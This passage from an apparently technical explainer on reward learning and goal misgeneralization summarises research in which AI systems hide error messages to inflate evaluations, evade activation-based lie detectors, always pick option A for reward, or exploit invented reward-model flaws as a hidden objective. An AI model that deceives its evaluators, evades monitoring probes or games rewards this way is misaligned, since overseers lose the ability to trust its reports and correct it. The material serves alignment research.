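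If the person sees only part of what happened, G₁ and G₂ become averages over what the person believes might have happened. Suppose the engineer sees a diamond on the screen and is 90% sure that it is real. If a night with the real diamond scores g and a night with a convincing fake scores f, her feedback depends only on 0.9g + 0.1f. Her true scores, g = 1 and f = 0, give 0.9, but so do g = 0 and f = 9. If an obvious theft scores 0 in both cases, no number of comparisons can distinguish her goal from one that scores the real diamond 0 and a convincing fake 9.

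In general, another score G̃ fits the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ averages to zero under every belief the person might form. (G′ must also be a possible sum of rewards over time.) In the example, G′ is −1 for the real diamond and +9 for the fake. Lang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can pick out the true score from the others without some further assumption or bias. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *partial identifiability* for such cases, in which several rewards are equally plausible given the feedback.

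Ordinary RLHF does worse than this, because it assumes that people see everything. It would give the real diamond and the fake the same score of 0.9, and the robot would then choose whichever was easier. Lang and colleagues name two ways in which such training goes wrong, both measured against a policy that is best by the true score:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the AI system looks better to the evaluator while making the evaluator overestimate it more.
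- *Overjustification*: the system makes the evaluator underestimate it less, but at a cost to the true score.

They illustrate both with an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. In one case, the assistant can hide error messages. If a failed installation leaves no trace, a trusting user assumes the assistant never tried. The user rates that above a failure, so training rewards hiding errors. In the other case, a successful installation normally prints nothing. A suspicious user assumes the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read.

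Lang and colleagues consider the case where the true state fully determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that if a policy is optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal, it shows at least one of these two failures compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF does not rank as optimal.

Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account. In four small simulations with an artificial evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour and the new version found it three times, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

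The ambiguity can disappear if the engineer's beliefs vary. Suppose the lens is dusty on some nights, and she is then only 50% sure that the diamond on the screen is real. Her feedback on those nights depends on 0.5g + 0.5f, which equals 0.5. If the dust doesn't matter to her, this equation and the earlier one have only one solution, g = 1 and f = 0. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proves more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of relevant features that can occur.

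This requires knowing that the engineer's confidence levels were 90% and 50%, although small errors in these figures cause only small errors in the result. A more basic obstacle is that the recovered score depends on whether the diamond is real. A training program can therefore use the score as a reward only if it can distinguish a real diamond from a fake, and information about what the engineer wants does not give it a way to do that.

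### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about ARC's problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the situation as a graph that shows which facts influence which others, what the AI system and the evaluator can each observe, and what determines the reward. An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world. A system that instead gives the answer the evaluator would consider right is an *evaluation simulator*.

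The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The evaluator never makes a mistake in the training conditions but does in some other condition.
- The training method rewards agreement with the evaluator, and is *indifferent* between all systems that perform optimally in training. This means that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.
- The system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so nobody has to work out what "the diamond" refers to.

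Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for answers that match the evaluator's. As long as the evaluator is right, the same behaviour is best under both rewards. A system that always matches the evaluator therefore performs optimally throughout training, so an indifferent training method may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, that system gives the wrong answer.

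Friedl and colleagues summarise this result as showing that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which comes close to stating that training might produce the simulator. The formal version is still useful because it shows that even perfect feedback would not guarantee honesty, so collecting such feedback is not enough to solve ARC's problem. It also shows that the problem does not depend on confusion about what words mean, since the third assumption rules that out.

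### Certainty and likelihood

The theorem shows that training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not give the probability that training will produce a simulator. In real training, the starting weights and learning biases make some solutions much more likely than others, and they might usually favour honest ones.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) sets out a case that training could teach a model to tell the truth even where the feedback contains errors. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and a pretrained model may already have a strong concept of what is true, so telling the truth could be the simplest way to fit the feedback. The paper cites a 2023 study in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes.

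The compression formula of Marty and colleagues, L + N × D, suggests when this should happen. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the honest rule and the simulator predict the labels equally well, so D is the same for both. The rule with the shorter description, L, then has the lower total for any number of labels, N. Now suppose the evaluator makes predictable mistakes on 1% of questions. The honest rule wastes about 0.08 bits per label, and the simulator wastes none. If the simulator takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes lower after about 12,400 labels. More feedback from the same flawed evaluator could therefore make honesty less likely. This agrees with another result of Friedl and colleagues, that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every system that performs optimally is dishonest.

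Which rule has the shorter description depends on the base model. Pretraining on human text teaches a model a great deal about both the world and what people would say about it, so both rules may be short. Christiano and colleagues consider it possible that models will become less comprehensible as they improve. It would then become harder to tell whether a model's words express what it has represented or only predict what a person would say.

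Some evidence suggests that honesty can spread beyond the cases used to train it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that reveals what the main one conceals. The researchers tested this on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in a reward system. The persona detected the exploits with 96% accuracy, although an outside observer could not have recognised them as exploits. When the researchers activated the persona in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often listed the exploits, although they had never trained it to do so. They acknowledge that the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts.

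### Signals from inside the network

The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but read different parts of the predictor. A loss that also depends on the network's activations can therefore give them different gradients, and the argument about identical robots does not apply to such a loss.

It is hard to decide which activations to reward. Suppose the engineer trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the robot's activations, to detect whether the diamond is in the vault. If her examples come only from nights when the camera was right, the probe may instead detect whether the camera shows a diamond, since both fit the labels perfectly. Training the probe then has the same ambiguity as training the robot. She needs some other reason to trust the probe, such as an understanding of how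 the network computes the camera image from the diamond's position.

Training can also teach a model to evade a probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with an activation-based lie detector can produce either honest models or models that deceive without triggering the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

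### Describing a better judge

Harris and colleagues propose a method that leaves the flawed feedback unchanged. During training, they add a description of the evaluator to each example. When people later use the model, they describe to it a better evaluator than any in the training data. Harris and colleagues hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator and extend that pattern to the better one.

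In their first experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on answers to political questions, each written from a progressive or conservative viewpoint and labeled as such in the prompt. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. An automated grader rated 64.8% of its answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered a little less than half of the even-handedness that the biased data had removed.

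The second experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to judge whether it was correct. Correctly disagreeing always earned a reward of 1, while wrongly agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt described this varying reward as the evaluator's suggestibility. At test time, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility. The rate of wrongly agreeing was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels, and accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These figures are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label well in six of them and failed to in three.

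This is a fairly easy version of the problem. Whenever s was below 1, disagreeing with a wrong answer received more reward than agreeing, so training directly rewarded honesty under the stricter labels. The model only had to continue a trend from training. The reward also depended on the correct sum, which the researchers knew in every case.

The political experiment is closer to the vault case, since no training example came from an unbiased writer and the model had to rely on what it had learned about the word "unbiased" in pretraining. An engineer could similarly label her examples "judged from the camera" and later ask for answers that would satisfy "a judge who has looked inside the vault". The model might then report whether the diamond is there, or it might predict what people would expect such a judge to say, and the two answers are the same as long as the camera is right.

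## How training selects among goals that fit the data

If the engineer opens the vault by hand on a few nights and bases the reward on what she finds, a robot that protects the diamond can get a higher reward than one that protects the camera's picture of it. Whether training then favours the first robot depends on how often she checks and how much reward the second robot loses when she does.

### The pressure against a proxy goal

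Pursuing a *proxy goal* yields as much reward as pursuing the intended goal on most training episodes and less on the rest. If it yields D less reward on a fraction p of episodes, its average reward is lower by pD. For example, if p is 1 in 10,000 and D is 1, the full reward for an episode, the difference is 0.0001.

Training easily misses a difference this small. In batches of 1,000 nights, about nine batches in ten contain no separating night. If the robot also fails one night in ten for unrelated reasons, random variation in those failures hides a difference of 0.0001 until the engineer averages over about nine million nights. A clumsy habit that lowers the reward by 1% every night creates a hundred times as much pressure.

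Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of this selection. The model treats a trained system as a mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only how often the system uses each one. Suppose the robot follows the intended policy with probability q and the proxy policy otherwise. The intended policy's reward is (1 − q)pD above average, so its score rises at the rate q(1 − q)pD, and the proxy's score falls equally fast. The log-odds of the intended policy therefore grow at the rate

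2q(1 − q)pD.

With exact gradients, a step size of 1 and D = 1, raising q from 10% to 90% takes about 660 steps if p is 2% and about 130,000 if p is 0.01%. Starting q at 1% instead of 10% makes this take more than four times as long. The proxy always disappears eventually, but a real training run may stop long before then.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a mixture in a small language model. They fine-tuned it to reply half the time as "Alice", who answers only questions marked A, and half the time as "Bob", who answers only questions marked B. The questions differed only in their marks. After reinforcement learning on questions marked A, the model almost always replied as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on those marked B. This mixture was artificial, and ordinary training also changes the policies themselves.

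### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first clear demonstration of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the 100,000 generated training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

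The reward was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the developer's stated goal is itself an imperfect proxy.

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and they did so more reliably still with larger shares. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 10 points on each of these levels, so an average difference of at most 0.2 points per level was enough to change the agents' behavior.

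The share needed also depends on D. In a maze game, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner hardly hurts their performance when the cheese is nearby.

Proxies can also be easier to learn because they give more frequent feedback. In a third game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the agent finds keys more often than it opens chests.

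### Minimax regret training

An engineer who knows the proxy can add more episodes that separate it from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a method that does not require knowing the proxy. While the agent trains, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's *regret* is highest. Regret on a level is the best possible expected reward minus the agent's own expected reward. An agent that pursues the proxy has a regret of D on levels that separate the two goals and little regret on other levels, so the adversary should keep choosing separating levels, which raises p from 1 in 10,000 towards 1.

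They prove one theorem about ordinary training and one about this method. Both theorems assume that rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and both allow training to end a small margin ε short of the optimum.

- Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed set of levels. If separating levels make up a share of at most ε, an agent that fully pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal.
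- *Minimax regret* training minimises the highest regret that an adversary can find. An agent within ε of the minimum loses at most ε on any mix of levels.

In the second proof, the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect agent would have no regret on any level. A nearly optimal agent therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε.

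The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese usually lay in the corner of a maze, and in another it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training misgeneralized until that share reached about 10% in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

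In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods tested went to the cheese at a share of 1%. The best method used an adversary that edited stored levels and had access to the exact maximum reward for each. It performed well in all three games at every share above zero.

In practice, an engineer would usually have to estimate the maximum reward. When the same adversary used the agent's best score so far on a level as its estimate, the method did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. The agent was unlikely to score high by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low. When the original set had no separating levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some.

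Minimax regret also requires a correct reward on the separating levels. A simulated vault could provide one for goal C, because its programmer knows where the diamond is. A reward based on the camera would be wrong on those levels, regardless of how the adversary chose them.

### Ties and head starts

If p is zero, pursuing either goal earns the same reward, as with the diamond and its picture when nobody tampers with the camera. In the mixture model, the policy that starts with the larger share then tends to win. Suppose the robot follows the intended policy 20% of the time, an equally rewarded proxy 40% of the time, and a policy that always fails the remaining 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so the intended policy's score rises at the rate 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the proxy's at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the policy with the larger share keeps increasing its lead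 in such cases.

A proxy could start with an advantage because of simplicity bias, earlier training or, according to counting arguments, the large number of weight settings that produce it.

### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured the influence of earlier training. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The goals "go to red things" and "go to crosses" both fit training on a red cross perfectly. Some agents then trained on a second object. In total, there were 108 agents with different training histories. They tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

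The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Each object was given a single score, fitted to an agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs so that preferred objects scored higher. These scores predicted about 90% of the clear preferences in the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent trained on a red diamond cared more about red. After training on a second object, agents often still valued features of the first.

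To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent with ten numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value is v = φ·Sw, where φ marks its colour and shape, and S is a fitted matrix that describes how strongly the agent learns each feature and how features interfere with one another. Simulated training on an object changes w by

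(1/τ − v) Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖².

This brings the object's value to 1/τ, which is about 1.43 with the fitted τ. If the agent already values red, a red cross starts closer to that target, so there is less left for the cross shape to learn. Starting from zero, the fitted numbers give these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
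| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In both two-stage cases, the agent ends up valuing the first shape more than the second. The trained agents showed similar effects. When two goals shared a feature, that feature grew stronger and the new feature in the second goal stayed weaker than it otherwise would have been.

Across 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, the method predicted 87.7% of clear preferences. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young left out how often the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that used only the last training stage predicted 77.3%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order predicted 87.1%. The training history therefore matters a great deal, but the order of the stages adds little on average. Order can still change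 the outcome when goals share a feature.

The study covered one network design, one training algorithm and one type of task, with at most two stages. Even so, 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents, could predict a lot, which is encouraging. A method like this might let an engineer compare training plans before running them, although real goals may not split neatly into features like colour and shape.

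### When the answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created the same ambiguity for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models with reinforcement learning. The reward was always accurate, but because the correct answer was always option A, a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

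Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% of the problems correctly, while a version trained on shuffled options answered 82% correctly. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. This difference may arise because a model that solves 82% of the problems scores lower during training than one that always chooses A, and the gap shrinks as the model gets better at mathematics. Mishra and colleagues caution that size alone does not determine which models learn the shortcut.

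Some models kept the ability to solve the problems but stopped using it to choose an answer. One correctly worked out that two drinks differed in price by $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An automated judge found that the biased Qwen2.5 3B reached the right solution but chose the wrong option on about 66% of questions. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19%.

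The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, the biased Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A about 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after unbiased training. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. So it had learned to prefer a position rather than violence, but that preference still produced harmful answers.

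Another 200 training steps with shuffled options fixed some models but only partly fixed others. Afterward, two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from subjects other than mathematics. An engineer who tested only on mathematics could therefore overestimate how much of the proxy the extra training had removed.

### Whether anyone can read off a system's goal

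In all these experiments, researchers infer a system's goals from its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard used the example of the mouse and its cheese to argue that such inferences depend on the observer's interpretation. They add that looking inside the network may not help, because different weights can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the weights could not identify which task a network had learned.

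That experiment is weak evidence that a network's goal can't be identified. Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its list of weights but not what it computes, so the raw weights are a poor place to look for a goal. Testing each network on new examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned.

New situations can also rule out interpretations. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall" both fitted the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues then added an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, which counts against "go to the wall". However, the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. This partly supports Rajcic and Søgaard, since no single goal described both that part and the part that chose actions.

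*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a language model's activations. The model's performance at reaching a target square on a grid did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. Arghal and colleagues note that testing an agent in chosen environments can in principle identify its goal, but only under assumptions that language models are unlikely to meet, including perfect generalization.

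Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, and they recommend observing systems in realistic simulations. That may be enough for the engineer if she can put a glass replica in the vault and see what the robot does, without settling whether it "really" wants diamonds or shiny stones. The harder problem is that she can test only the situations she thinks of, and a robot with a different goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

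## Intermediate steps and verbal descriptions as routes to hard objectives

In the maze and video-game experiments, agents had to learn their goals from rewards. An engineer who already knows the goal can also show the robot the intermediate steps behind each right answer, or state the goal in words. Goal B, keeping an odd number of the switches in S on, is practically impossible to learn from final answers alone when S is large. Either kind of help can make it easy to learn if the engineer knows S.

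### Parity with the working shown

Suppose S contains 50 of 100 switches. The engineer labels each pattern with the final answer and with running totals, which record whether the first switch in S is on, whether an odd number of the first two are on, and so on up to all 50. If switches are written as +1 and −1, each total is the previous total times the next switch in S. To learn a step, the robot has to find which two of at most 149 numbers (100 switches and 49 earlier totals) to multiply. There are at most about 11,000 such pairs, so by the statistical query calculation about 11,000 patterns are enough. With only the final answer, the robot has to find S among about 10²⁹ possible sets of 50 switches.

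The totals make the problem easy because anyone could identify S by comparing them with the patterns. This works because two consecutive totals differ exactly when the switch that separates them is on.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn from such steps. The steps form a tree that starts with the parities of pairs of switches, continues with the parities of pairs of pairs, and ends with the parity of the whole of S. During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps whenever it predicts the next one, a practice called *teacher forcing*. SGD then learns the parity of any n/2 of n switches with polynomially many examples and updates.

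After training, the network relies on its own earlier steps, so mistakes could build up. But the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 63 steps is wrong on one pattern in a thousand, the final answer is wrong at most 6.3% of the time.

Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, to compute the parity of 16 out of 32 bits. It learned nothing in over two million training steps when given only the final answers, but learned the task easily when also given the intermediate answers.

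The theorem extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Each calculation consists of a polynomial number of simple logical operations, and the engineer can supply the result of each operation. The theorem therefore covers pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict from final answers alone. The vault's one-time codes remain safe as long as the steps are kept secret, because only someone with the secret key could write them down.

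Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, show where the training signal comes from in a one-layer transformer that writes out the same kind of tree. At the start, its attention is uniform, so each step averages all the earlier numbers. The gradient for a step contains averages of the form E[t·a·b], where t is the correct result of the step and a and b are two earlier numbers. This product is always 1 for the right pair, because t = ab, and averages to about zero for most other pairs. With slightly more than n² examples, a single large update therefore concentrates attention on the right pair. A fixed function then turns the average of the two numbers into their product by sending 0 to −1 and both 1 and −1 to 1. Kim and Suzuki chose this function to suit two-bit parities, so the network did not have to learn it.

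Writing out the steps also lets a one-layer transformer represent more functions, since Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that such a transformer cannot compute parity for every input length in a single pass.

Kim and Suzuki also prove that training on final answers is slower, but for polynomial amounts of data the proved gap is small. With n¹⁵ examples, training on final answers takes more than about n updates instead of one. Their experiments show a much clearer difference. They used 100,000 patterns of 64 switches, with 32 in S:

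- Trained on final answers, the network never did better than a guess.
- Trained on the steps, but without teacher forcing, it learned some of them. Its errors then accumulated, and the final answer remained a guess.
- With teacher forcing, it solved the problem. It also did so without teacher forcing when a filter switched off the later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

Lintilhac and Shaikh derive a similar contrast for transformers. When the task is to compute the parity of all the inputs, their error guarantee worsens linearly with input length if the network writes out intermediate steps, but exponentially if it does not.

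### The globality barrier

Other tasks share parity's difficulty. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of an input a learner has to consider at once. A task's *globality degree* is the smallest number of input items that together carry a usable amount of information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each kind of item occurs. The parity of 50 out of 100 switches has a globality degree of 50, because any 49 switches carry no information about the answer.

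"How Far Can Transformers Reason? The Globality Barrier and Inductive Scratchpad" conjectures that an ordinary transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

Suppose a building has 2n rooms, and its passages form either one large ring or two separate rings of n rooms each. A robot receives a list of the passages in random order and has to decide whether it can walk from one given room to another. No set of n − 1 passages reveals which layout the building has, so the robot must consider at least n passages together, which means the globality degree is at least n. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer with 10 million weights on this kind of problem, and it failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7. For models with up to 85 million weights, the amount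 of training needed also rose rapidly with n.

The conjecture is unproved in general, but Abbe and colleagues prove the negative half for a variant with one ring or three, and for gradient descent on full averages. Their proof also covers a transformer that writes notes before it answers, as long as training supervises only the answer, so the ability to write notes is not enough by itself for the transformer to learn the task.

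Transformers learn the task easily if training supervises the notes. A transformer that learns to list the rooms in order, starting from the guard post, has to find only one passage at a time, which lowers the globality degree to 3. For parity with running totals, the degree falls to 2.

Even so, the skill may not carry over to longer problems. Transformers trained on routes of 6 steps failed on routes of 12. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by letting each step depend only on the question and the previous step. With the same change, a transformer trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. So an engineer who wants the robot to pursue a goal in larger buildings than it trained in has to choose the form of the steps carefully.

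### Rare, noisy and temporary steps

Most text gives answers with few intermediate steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) asked how many training examples need to include these steps. They trained transformers on parity examples, where a share p showed running totals and the rest gave only the final answer. The transformers learned to produce running totals and a correct answer with probability p, and guessed otherwise. When the transformers always chose the most probable next symbol, they did no better than chance unless p was above about a third.

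This threshold arises because a worked answer begins with the value of the first switch, which a short answer happens to match half the time. After writing that value, the transformer continues only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

Reinforcement learning gets past the threshold. Worked answers are always right and guesses are right half the time, so if training keeps only the correct answers, the odds of a worked answer double in each round. One round raises p from 25% to 40%. Starting from one in a million, p passes a third after 19 rounds, if the model produces enough answers to include some worked ones. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this succeeds as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare. In their experiments with 50 bits and p = 25%, ordinary training on about ten million examples left accuracy at chance, and reinforcement learning then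 quickly raised it to 100%.

Probably no efficient learner can learn parity when some of the labels are wrong, but *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that the problem becomes tractable with step-by-step traces, even if the traces are noisy and come from several sources.

A network trained to write out the steps can learn to answer without them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the steps with blanks in stages, one level of the tree at a time. Their four-layer transformer learned to compute the parity of 16 out of 30 switches in a single pass, with 100% accuracy. They had assigned each layer to one level of the tree in advance, so an ordinary transformer might not absorb the steps as neatly.

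In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model forms its own intermediate notes while it trains on the parity of increasingly long prefixes of the input. The notes don't need labels, but someone still has to supply the answers for the shorter prefixes. Like dense rewards, this method depends on a person who already knows what counts as progress.

### A goal stated in one sentence

The learning results support the claim that goal B is hard to instill by giving final answers or rewards to a network that has no other information about S, but not the broader claim that goal B is hard to instill by any method.

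The engineer could instead tell a language model which 50 switches are in S and ask it to keep an odd number of them on. Her list takes at most 100 bits, one per switch to mark whether it is in S. The statistical query bound no longer applies, because the list leaves only one candidate for S.

The model still has to compute the parity of the listed switches. But this is one general skill that it can practise on any list, and pretraining on text about counting and odd numbers plausibly teaches it. If the list is long, the model can write out running totals.

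How hard a function is to learn from random weights is a poor guide to how hard the corresponding goal is to instill in a pretrained model. It matters more whether people can express the goal in concepts the model already has.

### Training on documents that describe an objective

A prompt affects the model only while it is present. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) instead put a described objective into the weights of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective was to do whatever is favoured by *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's responses during RLHF.

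They invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then trained the model on about 520,000 synthetic documents, including paper abstracts and company memos, that described all the flaws. Finally, they used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the flaws. No stage of training reinforced exploiting the other five. The table gives how often the model exploited a flaw when it had the opportunity:

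| Stage | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The documents taught the model the invented facts. On multiple-choice questions about them, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. Its behaviour hardly changed at that stage, partly because each document began with a tag that limited the document's effect on ordinary conversations. Later, as the model learned to exploit the 47 flaws, it also began to exploit the other five. This happened much less when Marks and colleagues left out the documents, so the description seems to have determined how the training generalised.

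The model also exploited new flaws that it encountered only in a news article in the prompt. Its responses showed the same preference less often when the article attributed it to other groups, such as mathematicians, so general suggestibility does not explain the result. Still, a model with a rate of 45% is not pursuing the flaws consistently, and the original model's rate of 17% shows that responses sometimes fit a flaw by accident.

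*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta. Training on pairs of better and worse responses made the model exploit held-out flaws. Fine-tuning on good responses alone did not, although it had for Marks and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited several flaws and when it processed the documents about them. This suggests a common mechanism, but the feature was also active on unrelated technical text.

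### From following an instruction to having a goal

A model that follows an instruction in its prompt has at most the goal of following instructions, not the goal that the instruction describes. But further training can make the behaviour independent of the prompt. Marks and colleagues created fine-tuning examples by instructing the model to maximise the reward model's score, then deleted the instruction from the examples. The fine-tuned model exploited the reward model's flaws without the instruction.

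For goal B, this method doesn't help if the engineer gives the robot the list of 50 switches, records its correct answers and then deletes the list. The remaining data are switch patterns with final answers, and learning S from those is the original hard problem. To get around the bound, she has to keep the robot's running totals in the examples or also train it on documents that list the switches.

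Even if the behaviour no longer depends on a prompt, the goal may not be final in Bostrom's sense. The model might exploit the flaws to get high scores, or because the documents portray AI systems as behaving that way. Marks and colleagues avoid this question by counting a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across many settings, including new ones. By that standard, they instilled the objective at least in part.

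### What a description cannot supply

Even if nobody knows which switches belong to S, the engineer can tell the model to find the subset that fits the 110 labelled patterns and then keep an odd number of its switches on. A model that can write and run programs could find the subset by Gaussian elimination, which the statistical query bound does not cover. This approach fails for rules that no efficient algorithm can find, such as a pseudorandom function whose key is lost.

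A description also has to use concepts the model already has. Documents can define new concepts in terms of old ones, so they could probably teach the robot a new security check that consists of familiar steps. They are less useful for teaching it to recognise forged signatures if experts cannot explain how they do it. The robot then has to learn from examples, and the limits on doing so apply again.

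A robot and a speaker may mean different things by the same words. Goal C, to keep the diamond in the vault whatever the camera shows, fits in one sentence. But the robot might count an identical laboratory-grown stone as the diamond, or take "in the vault" to mean that a careful observer would conclude the diamond is there. The engineer can rule out the cases she thinks of, but only in words that the robot could misunderstand in the same way.

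Testing helps the engineer only where she knows the right answer. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that developers can train specific behaviours but lack control over the objectives that result. They could check the objective on the five held-out flaws because they had invented them and knew what exploiting each one would look like. The engineer has no such check for a fake diamond that she cannot distinguish from the real one.

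## What more parameters, data and compute add

With a larger training budget, the engineer still cannot tell whether a convincing diamond is fake. The larger budget does help with most of the other limits, some much more than others.

### What a thousandfold budget buys

When the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the switches, doubling the training budget lets training handle one more switch. Getting from 30 switches, where training stalled in experiments, to 100 takes 70 more doublings, or 35 years if the budget doubles every six months.

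If only k of the n switches matter, each additional relevant switch multiplies the computation needed by about n. This estimate is too high for walls with few switches. With 50 switches, going from three relevant ones to four multiplies the number of possible subsets by about 12 rather than 50.

The table applies rules like these to a thousandfold increase in whichever resource is scarce: examples, training steps or attempts. It ignores constants.

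| Limit | What 1,000 times the budget buys |
|---|---|
| Rapidly varying target on a circle | About 32 times the frequency |
| Rare situations that separate two goals | Situations about 32 times rarer |
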